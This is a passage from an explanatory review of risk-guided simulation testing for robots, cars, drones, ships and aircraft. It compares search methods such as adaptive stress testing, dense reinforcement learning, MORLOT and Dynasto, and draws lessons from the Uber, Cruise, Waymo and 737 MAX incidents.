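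Guided search found more examples of each type, which can help engineers work out the cause and makes them less likely to dismiss a collision as a quirk of the simulator. But it offered only a small improvement for a team that wants to know every way the robot can hurt someone.

Adigun, Huck and colleagues (2023) focused on this distinction in *Risk-driven Online Testing and Test Case Diversity Analysis for ML-enabled Critical Systems*. They tested a simulated collaborative robot with several search algorithms, then grouped similar failures to see how varied each algorithm's results were. They also analysed the groups using interpretable machine-learning models.

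The replication package for *Risk-driven Online Testing* contains results for four algorithms: a genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy, simulated annealing and random search. The evolution strategy works in much the same way as the genetic algorithm. Simulated annealing changes one test at a time and sometimes accepts a less dangerous one, which can help it escape a local optimum.

Adigun and colleagues concluded that risk metrics were effective for generating tests. They ranked the algorithms by the diversity of their tests and warned that choosing an algorithm only by the number of failures it finds may be misleading.

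A search that finds 100 failures with two causes reveals fewer problems to fix than one that finds 40 failures with five. Guided searches tend to find similar failures repeatedly because a small change to a dangerous test usually produces another dangerous test. If the arm hits a person's hand when the person is walking at 1.2 metres per second, it will probably do so at 1.21 as well. Rewarding the search for each failure encourages this repetition, so one remedy is to reduce the reward for a failure that closely resembles earlier ones.

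The number of failure groups, used to measure diversity, depends on which features the researchers compare and how similar two failures must be to count as the same. If they compare walking speeds but ignore lighting, they may put two unrelated detector errors in one group. Diversity also doesn't measure severity, so a team should count kinds of failure separately for each severity class.

### Which of these robots had learned components?

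Most of these results come from conventional robots. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger assumed that the robots followed fixed programs and always reacted to the worker in the same way. Lesage and Alexander's arm moved back and forth between two points. The delivery robot planned its path with a mathematical model of its own movement and the worker's. In its tests, reinforcement learning controlled the simulated worker, not the robot. Adigun and colleagues, by contrast, designed their method for systems with machine-learned components and presented their collaborative robot as an example of such a system.

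Engineers can use the results for conventional robots to decide how to search through a worker's movements, which is just as necessary when the robot uses a learned detector. The results are less useful for finding the detector's errors. A slow light curtain responds late whatever the worker looks like, but a detector may miss a hand only when the worker wears grey gloves in low sun. The search therefore has to vary the scene's appearance as well as the worker's actions. Adding five kinds of glove and five lighting conditions to Huck and colleagues' example would increase the number of simulations from 33,250 to 831,250.

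The risk metric may also stop guiding the search. Huck warns that a metric gives little guidance when it stays the same over large areas of the search space. At the assembly bench, for example, the arm slows to a very low speed whenever the detector reports a nearby hand. If that speed is below the critical limit, every such run scores zero, whether the detector found the hand in every image or almost lost it.

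One solution is to include in the metric the share of recent images in which the detector missed the hand. The search could then account for the effect of low sun, which raised the misses from none to four images in ten even though the arm still slowed in time. No one would have to label these images, because the simulator already provides the hand's position.

Checking a simplified model first, as Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues did, is also harder with a learned component. The model has to describe how each part of the system behaves, and Huck notes that this is difficult when a part is a neural network whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The model could include the possibility that the detector misses any hand at any time, but it would then flag almost every sequence that brings a hand near the moving arm, and most of the testing would again have to be done in simulation.

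## What has risk-guided testing found in vehicles, drones and aircraft?

Most of the robot trials used cells with planted flaws, whereas cars and aircraft that are close to release fail much less often. Random tests on them can run for a long time without finding anything, so guided search has more to offer. In an aircraft warning system, it found near-collisions that random simulation missed in the same computing time, and in cars and drones it found several times as many failures as other methods. However, many of these searches only look for situations that bring two objects close together. They do not estimate how probable those situations are, and they mostly treat all collisions as equally bad. The tested system could not have avoided some of the collisions they counted.

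### Searching for the most likely failure

A search that can change the surroundings without limit can make almost any vehicle crash, because it can always have an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. *Adaptive stress testing*, from 2015, instead looks for the most probable way to make a system fail.

The simulator advances in short time steps. At each step, the search chooses the *disturbances*, meaning anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's turn. A probability model, built from data or expert judgement, gives the probability *p* of each disturbance in the current situation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, score each run as follows:

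score = Σ ln p + R, if the run ends in a failure

score = Σ ln p − d, if it does not

*R* is a fixed reward, and *d*, the miss distance, measures how far the run was from a failure. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so improbable disturbances lower the score. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest score is also the most probable. A reinforcement-learning program repeats the simulation many times to raise the score.

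Suppose a run has ten steps and an ordinary disturbance has a probability of 0.5. One crash requires a single violent swerve with a probability of one in a million. Another requires three mildly unusual moves, each with a probability of 0.05. The first crash has a probability of 10⁻⁶ × 0.5⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the second has a probability of 0.05³ × 0.5⁷, or about 10⁻⁶. The search scores the second crash higher because it is 500 times as likely.

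The designer has to scale the terms carefully. If *R* is zero, the second crash scores about −13.8. An uneventful run that misses by five metres scores −6.9 − 5 = −11.9, so the search would rank it above the crash. Measuring the same miss in feet lowers its score to −23.3, which is below the crash's. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large enough gap between the reward for a failure and the penalty for a miss.

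The most likely single run also isn't necessarily an example of the most common type of failure. If one crash has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and another can happen in a thousand slightly different ways, each half as probable, the search would return the first even though the second type is 500 times as common.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

The method was first used on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for airliners. ACAS X monitors nearby aircraft and issues instructions to pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018 as the successor to TCAS, the system already in use.

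Lee and colleagues defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow, and a model learned from US radar data supplied the probabilities. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one.

The prototype was a compiled program, so the search could not read or reset its internal state. Instead, the search controlled each run by choosing the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search could return to a promising moment by replaying the run from the beginning. It used Monte Carlo tree search to select which moments to revisit, a method that Huck and colleagues later used for simulated factory workers.

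The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison, random simulation found none within the same computing time, while tree search found more the longer it ran. The encounters began with aircraft already likely to come close, and the search then looked for the worst continuation, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

Most of these near-collisions required a rare combination of events. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. In others, a pilot first flew in the opposite direction to the instruction, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards the other. Lee and colleagues judged such sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulation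 left out the earlier alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. Programming ACAS X to intervene sooner could prevent some of these cases, but pilots would get more unnecessary alarms.

One failure with three aircraft was more useful to the developers. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then told them all to follow the same climb rate, so they came closer horizontally without separating vertically. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem and was working on it, so the search had found a real weakness without being told where to look.

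Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the search for making one fail while the other stayed safe. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each encounter. ACAS X alone failed in 28 runs from 10 encounters, and TCAS alone failed in 39 runs from 22 encounters. ACAS X tends to alert later, which reduces false alarms but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Teams that retrain a neural network could use the same technique to look for cases that the old version handled and the new one does not.

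### From aircraft to cars and ships

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. The new approach was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied stress testing to the software that predicts an aircraft's path from its flight plan. In one failure it reports, the predicted arc ran about three nautical miles past the point where it should have ended. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) mentions that the method has also been used outside transport, to test language models that make plans, with changes to the prompt as the disturbances.

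*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, November 2026) applied a version of the method to a ship's collision-avoidance system. Earlier researchers had let the search control another ship's acceleration at fixed intervals, so that ship could steer continuously towards its target or make abrupt turns that no real crew would make. Sitorus and colleagues instead let the search choose *waypoints*, points that a ship sails through on the way to its destination. The search could choose up to five for each of two hostile ships, and every new waypoint had to take the ship closer to its destination.

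They compared three learning algorithms, training each five times. The best caused a collision with the tested ship in an average of 66.8% of 100 traffic situations, and the other two averaged 65.2% and 51.8%. The best algorithm had a memory of earlier observations, which helps when part of the simulator's state is hidden. Its results ranged from 64% to 69%, compared with 58% to 71% for the nearly identical algorithm without memory. Memory seems to have made training more consistent without raising the average much, although five runs are few and each typically took more than five days. The comparison does not show how often randomly chosen waypoints would have caused a collision.

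The likelihood term is also weaker than the one for ACAS X. The score is higher for small changes of course, following a bell-shaped curve that the designers chose, with extra points for steering towards an interception. The curve makes the ships' paths smoother, but it doesn't estimate how often real ships behave that way.

### Keeping only the dangerous moments

Reinforcement learning has trouble with rare failures because nearly all of its training data is uneventful. In a long simulated drive, a crash may depend on two seconds of traffic, and the rest of the recording contains almost no information about how to cause a crash.

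In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) removed uneventful moments from the training data. For each moment, they calculated a cautious upper estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. They discarded the moments with no such danger and joined the rest, so that the reward for a crash passed directly from one critical moment to the one before it. On a simulated highway, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A program trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause more crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

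For testing, they trained the surrounding cars to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move only at selected moments. This makes crashes far more common than in ordinary traffic, so Feng and colleagues correct for it by *importance sampling*, which gives each run the weight

weight = probability in ordinary traffic / probability in the test

Suppose drivers cut in sharply once in 10,000 encounters, but the test makes them do so once in ten. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. With the right weights, the test gives the same crash rate on average as ordinary traffic would.

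The main simulation used 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. To estimate the crash rate with the same precision, Feng and colleagues needed about 190 million drives (76 million kilometres) in ordinary simulated traffic and an average of 91,000 (about 36,000 kilometres) in the trained environment, about 2,100 times fewer. The speed-up was about 1,000 times for a second driving model tested in the same environment without retraining the surrounding cars.

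Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained environment, but the number of drives needed fell by a smaller factor. If every crash had carried the same weight, roughly 9,400 drives would have been enough. The test needed about ten times as many because the weights varied, and a few heavily weighted crashes can change the estimate a great deal.

A high crash rate during training can also be misleading. In one version, the program learned from traffic that it controlled itself. It caused more and more crashes, but the resulting test environment underestimated the true crash rate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed driving policy.

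They also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track and an urban track. The surrounding traffic was computer-generated, so collisions with it could do no damage. They report that their method sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 across the simulations and track tests.

The baseline for the 2,100-fold speed-up was ordinary traffic in a simulator, not real roads or another guided search. The speed-up is a convincing measure of how much simulation the method saves, but the estimated crash rate is only as realistic as the traffic model. The method varies how other drivers behave, so it would not reveal failures such as low sun blinding the car's camera.

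*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense learning to adaptive testing. Training begins in critical situations, so there is no need to wait for them to arise. A situation counts as critical if the average of several estimates of the crash probability is above zero.

### Searching by distance alone

Many tests of driving systems use no traffic probabilities. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2023) describe MORLOT, which tries to make a system break several requirements within one testing budget. They used it to test Transfuser, a neural network that drives using a camera and a laser scanner. Transfuser was then the highest-ranked publicly available system on the leaderboard for CARLA, a detailed driving simulator.

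At each time step, MORLOT slightly changes the fog, the light, a pedestrian's movements, or the speed and steering of the car in front. For each requirement, it keeps a table of which changes have worked best in each situation. At most steps it follows the table for whichever unbroken requirement is closest to being broken, and at the rest it tries a random change. For five of the six requirements, closeness is measured as the inverse of a distance, such as the distance to a pedestrian.

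Ul Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with random search and with two evolutionary methods, MOSA and FITEST, which keep and alter the most promising tests. Each method ran ten times on each of three roads, with four hours per run. The table shows how many of each method's 30 runs broke each requirement.

| Requirement | Random | MOSA | FITEST | MORLOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
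| Do not hit another vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Do not hit a pedestrian | 16 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| Do not hit a fixed object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrive on time | 17 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Obey traffic lights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Only MORLOT made Transfuser hit another vehicle or break the rules at traffic lights. In one type of collision, the car in front stopped abruptly and drifted slowly out of the camera's view, and Transfuser drove into it. MOSA and FITEST did no better than random search overall. Each simulation took about five minutes, so four hours allowed only about 48. That is very few for MOSA and FITEST, which must fix a whole sequence of changes before each run and can score it only at the end, whereas MORLOT can react during the run.

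Random search made Transfuser arrive late more often than MORLOT did. The study's overall score gives a late arrival the same weight as hitting a pedestrian, so a team that cared about injuries would view MORLOT more favourably than the score suggests.

How a search represents its tests can matter as much as how it scores them. *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) introduced RILaST, which trains a neural network to compress a test into a short list of numbers and turn the list back into a test. The network learns from examples of varied, difficult tests, so changing the numbers slightly tends to produce another difficult test. An evolutionary search then adjusts these numbers instead of the position of every obstacle.

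Humeniuk and Khomh tested RILaST on a drone that avoids obstacles and on a system that keeps a car in its lane. It found between 3 and 4.6 times as many failures as the baselines. RILaST needs examples of difficult tests before it can start, so whether it saves time also depends on how long those examples take to collect.

In their drone example, the drone must fly 50 metres and stay at least 1.5 metres from every obstacle. The search minimises

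margin = smallest distance to an obstacle − 1.5 metres

A flight that passes 1.4 metres from an obstacle has a margin of −0.1 and counts as a failure, just as a crash does. The number of failures alone is therefore a poor measure of how many drones would have been damaged.

Distance can also be a poor guide to where a crash is likely. A car one metre from a parked van at walking pace may be safe, while a car 20 metres behind stopped traffic at motorway speed is not. *Time to collision*, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, accounts for speed. It still does not measure severity, since a car one second from impact may be closing at 5 or 100 kilometres an hour.

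*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) provides direct evidence that a better risk signal helps. Its tool, Foresee, picks out risky moments in simulated drives of the InterFuser driving model. In four scenarios, ranking moments by forecast risk led to 88 collisions from 237 selected moments, compared with 25 collisions from 291 moments when ranking by proximity.

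### Could the vehicle have avoided the crash?

A collision in a simulator does not always reveal a fault in the tested vehicle. If another car cuts in two metres ahead and brakes hard, even a perfect driver may hit it. Ul Haq and colleagues limited how the simulated pedestrian and other moving objects could behave, to rule out trivial failures such as a pedestrian running into the car. The resulting scenarios are physically possible, but the researchers do not claim they are likely. This is reasonable for a cautious safety test, but a team cannot use the results to estimate which failures will happen most often.

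Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, built a check for avoidable crashes into the search. They tested two learned controllers on a simulated two-lane highway with one hostile car. A crash is invalid if the hostile car cuts in or brakes too close to the tested car, or accelerates into it from behind. For two cars in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

D = (v₂² − v₁²)/2a + v₂t + 5 metres

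where *v₁* is the speed of the car in front, *v₂* the speed of the car behind, *a* the braking rate of both, and *t* the reaction time of the car behind. Humeniuk and colleagues use a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds.

If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres an hour, the minimum distance is 10 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it would be 30 metres. If the hostile car cuts in 15 metres ahead and brakes, the crash is the tested car's fault if the minimum is 10 metres and the hostile car's fault if it is 30. The shorter reaction time may suit a computer that reacts almost immediately, but a team should use the measured delay of its own vehicle, including the time its cameras need to recognise the other car.

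Dynasto trains a hostile car by reinforcement learning, with a large reward only for valid crashes. An evolutionary search then chooses different starting positions and speeds from which to replay the successful manoeuvres. With the same total budget, this found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained hostile car alone.

The choice of reward also strongly affects how well reinforcement learning works. An earlier reinforcement-learning method that rewarded every crash found fewer valid failures than a simple evolutionary search, but reinforcement learning did better than the search once the reward favoured valid crashes. A program rewarded for any crash will learn to cause the easiest ones, which the tested car often could not have prevented.

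### How many different failures are there?

Dynasto found about 200 failures for each controller, not counting near-duplicates. To see how many patterns these contained, Humeniuk and colleagues turned each failure into a sequence of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collision". They then grouped similar sequences, measuring similarity by how many events they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. This gave about 12 patterns for each controller.

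As with the groups of robot failures, the number depends on how similar two failures must be to count as the same. The researchers adjusted their method to match how they had already sorted about 100 failures into seven groups.

Guided search increased the number of failures found more than their variety, as it did for the mobile robot in the car factory. For one controller, using evolutionary search to choose the starting conditions revealed 31% more failures on average than choosing them at random. It also revealed slightly more failure patterns on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

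All of these failures came from the controllers' decisions. The simulator gave each controller the exact position and speed of both cars, so the tests could not show what happens when a camera misses a vehicle.

### Adding severity to the search

The table compares how six of these methods treat the two parts of risk.

| Method | How it treats likelihood | How it treats severity |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X | Uses a model learned from radar data | Scores all near-collisions equally |
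| Adaptive stress testing of ships | Favours small changes of course | Scores all collisions equally |
| Dense reinforcement learning | Uses a model learned from driving data | Records impact speeds but does not use them to choose tests |
| MORLOT | Only limits how fast the scene can change | Gives all six requirements equal weight |
| RILaST | Rewards a smaller safety margin, however unlikely the scene | Counts any breach of the limit as a failure |
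| Dynasto | Excludes crashes that break its distance rules | Gives all valid crashes the same final reward |

Feng and colleagues come closest to covering both the likelihood and the severity of crashes, since they compared crash types and speed differences at impact with those in ordinary simulated traffic. A team could use such results to estimate expected injuries, although the search was designed only to estimate the crash rate accurately.

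Adaptive stress testing would need only a small change to take severity into account. If *H* is the expected harm from the crash, the designer can add ln *H* to the reward for a failure. Among failing runs, the search then maximises

Σ ln p + ln H = ln(p₁ · p₂ · … · H)

which is the logarithm of likelihood multiplied by severity. Suppose the search finds a pedestrian collision at 30 kilometres an hour and another, half as likely, at 50. The hypothetical injury-risk curve used earlier gives a 5% chance of serious injury at the lower speed and 27% at the higher one. The original score prefers the slower collision because it is more likely. The new score prefers the faster one, whose risk is about 2.7 times as great.

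This works only with a believable probability model. Without one, the search could make every car drive as fast as the simulator allows. A team without traffic data can still use severity after the search. The simulator already records the speed at impact, so the team can sort Dynasto's 12 patterns by the injuries they would cause and investigate the most harmful first.

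## What happens when the risk ranking is wrong?

A ranking of hazards by expected harm is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, and it can mislead a team in four ways.

| Error | Example at the assembly bench | Effect on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard is missing from the list | Nobody thought of a sleeve catching in the gripper | The hazard gets no runs, except by accident |
| Severity is too low | The team expects a bruise, but a fixture behind the hand would turn it into a crush injury | The hazard gets too few runs, and the team may shrug off the failures it sees |
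| Likelihood is too low | The team assumes the detector copes well with gloves | The runs stop before the fault shows |
| The simulator misstates the danger | The simulated lens is always clean | The hazard may get plenty of runs, but their results are wrong |

### Why the errors last

Suppose the arm fails in 5% of runs with gloved hands, but the team thinks such failures are very rare and gives gloves only 10 of its 1,000 runs. There is about a 60% chance that all ten pass. If the team takes each round without a failure as support for its ranking and halves the number of glove runs in the next round, rounding down, gloves get 10, 5, 2 and 1 runs and then none. There is about a 40% chance that all 18 pass and the team misses the fault. If it had started with 100 glove runs, that chance would have been only 0.6%.

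Testing tends to correct overestimates of risk, because a hazard ranked too high gets many runs and the system passes them. The ranking errors that remain are therefore mostly underestimates, which are dangerous because they leave hazards with too few tests.

More runs do not correct a severity rating either, if the team records only passes and failures. Fifty failures labelled as bruises will keep that label until someone measures the contact force. A missing hazard is even harder to notice, because the results don't show that it was never tested. A search sometimes finds one by chance, as when Lesage and Alexander's simulated arm collided with workers without any of the unsafe commands the researchers were monitoring.

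A faulty simulator can mislead a team that tests a hazard thoroughly, since every false pass adds to its confidence.

### A pedestrian away from a crossing

Accident investigators seldom publish a company's ranking of its tests, so their reports rarely show that a bad ranking caused a crash, though they do show what the designers assumed.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

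The software predicted an object's path partly from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, it labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded the record of where she had been each time the label changed. For most of that time, it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

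The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the human operator to intervene. The operator was looking down while a television show streamed on her phone. The car hit the woman at about 63 kilometres an hour.

Uber was testing the car on a mapped 18-kilometre loop, by day and by night. The NTSB described what the software could predict, but that doesn't show how Uber ranked the risk of mid-block crossings. Local accident records would have supported a low rating, since NTSB investigators noted that no pedestrian had been injured or killed on that stretch in the previous ten years of records. By the rule of three, however, that record is compatible with a rate as high as about one such accident every three years, and it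 describes human drivers.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is encouraging for this crash, but it doesn't show how the software would respond to someone pushing a pram or a wheelchair.

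### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise said in its recall report the following month that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over instead of staying put.

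Pulling over makes sense if the main danger after a collision is a car blocking the road, but it is extremely dangerous if a person is trapped under the car. The recall report contains no risk ranking or list of earlier tests, so it does not show whether Cruise had overlooked this case or judged it too rare to test.

Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet would need to drive 30 million miles for a 95% chance of having one such collision. A tester who works backwards from the harm, asking what the car does after each kind of impact, can place a dummy under the bumper and find out in an afternoon.

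### School buses and closed lanes

Waymo's recalls show how a change in one part of a system can make another part dangerous. Its cars have long had a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The updated software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo described the fault to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

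The first known case happened on 22 September, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The company sent a repair to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called successful validation, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The filing does not describe the validation tests or how Waymo had ranked encounters with school buses before the release.

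Such a failure can happen often across a fleet even if it is rare per mile. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week and considered earlier incidents likely (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). At that rate, the 12 citations amount to roughly one per 1.2 million miles.

The incidents continued after the repair. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is preliminary and does not yet give a probable cause. A test of the driving software alone would have missed the assistant's mistake.

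In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether Waymo's software fix for school bus violations was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has not reached a conclusion. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

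A similar sequence of events occurred in motorway construction zones. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. The cars' priorities while driving do not show how Waymo ranked its tests.

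Waymo updated the software in June and returned to freeways. In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways after further construction-zone incidents. Within days, Waymo issued two more recalls, one again concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning places where a person directs traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

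### A severity rating in the official record

The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful comparison because investigators published a severity rating. MCAS, the system at fault, used fixed rules rather than machine learning. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow.

Boeing rated unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly counteract it. This rating greatly reduced how much Boeing had to prove, since US certification guidance allows a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion.

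Boeing tested its assumption about how pilots would respond by making the horizontal tail move by itself in a simulator. But it did not simulate the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. In the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, that failure also set off a stall warning and other alerts. The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how all those alerts would affect the pilots.

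A team running bench tests could make the same mistake by testing the emergency stop with a calm supervisor who knows a fault is coming. To check a severity rating that depends on someone's reaction, the tester has to reproduce both the cause of the failure and the confusion that comes with it.

### How far can a simulator be trusted?

Robotics researchers call the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world the *reality gap*. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured it for a self-driving car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They chose pedestrian scenarios in a simulator and repeated them with a real car on a test track in California. The track result matched the simulation in 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of those that were safe.

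Safe runs usually far outnumber unsafe ones, so a simulator can miss many real failures despite the reassuring second figure. Suppose it classes 10 scenarios as unsafe and 90 as safe. At these rates, about six of the 10 would be unsafe on the track, and so would about six of the 90. A team that tested only the 10 on the track would miss about half of the real failures. The percentages are rough because the trial was small and the researchers selected the scenarios, but they are a good reason to repeat some of the simulated passes on real hardware too.

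Recorded data can make simulated tests more realistic. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes Surrealist, a tool that ANYbotics adapted for its inspection robot. Surrealist recreates a recorded run in the simulator, then varies it to make it harder. During a six-month evaluation, the tool exposed weaknesses that manual testing had missed, and the company made it a required check before each release. This is good evidence that the tool finds problems in simulation, but it does not measure how many of them would recur on the real robot.

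### Keeping some runs for random tests

Reserving some runs for random tests protects against hazards that the ranking omits or places too low, but it can also increase expected harm, by an amount that depends on the budget. In the worked example with three known faults, reserving 6 of 30 runs raises expected harm by about 19%, because those runs would otherwise have tested the hand behind the fixture. Reserving 200 of 1,000 runs raises it very little, because most of the 200 would test bare hands, which the best split tests heavily anyway.

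If an unlisted hazard causes a failure in one ordinary run in 100, those 200 runs have an 87% chance of exposing it. If it causes a failure in one run in 10,000, the chance is 2%. A random reserve would therefore have been little help with the Cruise crash.

Hu and colleagues' experiment gives the idea some support, since random selection found some of the confident errors that DeepGini missed. But random draws from a simulator can vary only what the simulator contains, so part of the reserve should be physical runs with ordinary workers, clothes and tools.

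### Ranking again after every change

Updating the ranking after each round uses the latest evidence, but it can also reinforce a mistake, as the glove example shows. A minimum number of test runs makes this less likely. If gloves get at least ten runs in every round, they get at least 50 over five rounds, and the chance of missing the 5% fault falls from about 40% to 8%.

The school-bus recall is strong evidence for re-ranking all hazards after every software change, including those in parts of the system that nobody edited. Being 95% sure of catching a fault that occurs in 5% of runs takes 59 runs per situation. Testing 20 situations therefore takes 1,180 runs, more than the team's whole budget, every time it retrains the detector. Most of the repeat tests will have to run in simulation, with physical runs for the most severe hazards.

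### Second opinions and sensitivity checks

A second, independent team could repeat an exercise like the Siemens testers' in a morning. The disagreements in Khastgir and colleagues' experiment suggest that this would often expose a doubtful rating. The disagreements do not show which group was right or whether a second group finds more missing hazards. People with different jobs are more likely to overlook different things, so the second team should include someone who works at the bench.

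A *sensitivity check* takes even less work. The team changes one estimate at a time and sees whether the test plan changes. This table shows the results for the first 30 runs of the worked example, using the greedy rule.

| Change to the estimates | Bare hand | Gloved hand | Behind the fixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Bare-hand severity ten times as high | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Gloved-hand severity ten times as high | 0 | 8 | 22 |
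| Gloved-hand failure probability ten times as high | 0 | 18 | 12 |

An error about bare hands would not affect these runs, so it does not need to be settled yet. The failure probability for gloves matters most. It counts twice in the value of a run, since a more frequent failure does more harm and is easier to expose. A few early runs with gloves would therefore be worthwhile, even though the original plan has none. The check is only arithmetic and cannot reveal a hazard missing from the table.

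### Learning from the field

Incidents in use are the most direct evidence that a ranking is wrong, and sometimes the only evidence. The National Academies observe that some safety problems appear only once a system operates in the real world. Waymo's monitoring detected the school-bus fault three days before the first citation. The drawback of relying on incidents is that the failure has already happened in public.

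Outsiders can see things that a company misses or plays down. Media reports prompted NHTSA's school-bus investigation of Waymo, and the agency later wrote to the company about 19 violations that Austin's school district had documented. A team that collects only its own logs would miss such reports.

Near misses can warn engineers of a hazard before it causes a crash. In MazraehKhatiri's drone experiments, up to 89% of unsafe states followed unusual navigation patterns. A monitor trained on normal flights detected uncertain behaviour with up to 96% precision, sometimes 50 seconds before the danger. Engineers can recreate those moments in a simulator and add them to the list of hazards.

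A team that adds an incident to the list also needs to test variations of it. After the Phoenix events, useful tests would have varied the signs, cones, lighting and surrounding traffic, because the cars near San Francisco entered closed lanes differently, by driving between cones.

The company can also stop using the system where the ranking has failed. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and drove into it. An offline test of detection alone would have counted this as a success. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo began restricting driving that day at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, while it developed a permanent repair. Such restrictions reduce the number of trips the company can offer, but they take effect much sooner than retraining and retesting.

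## What do the results say about whether a system is safe enough?

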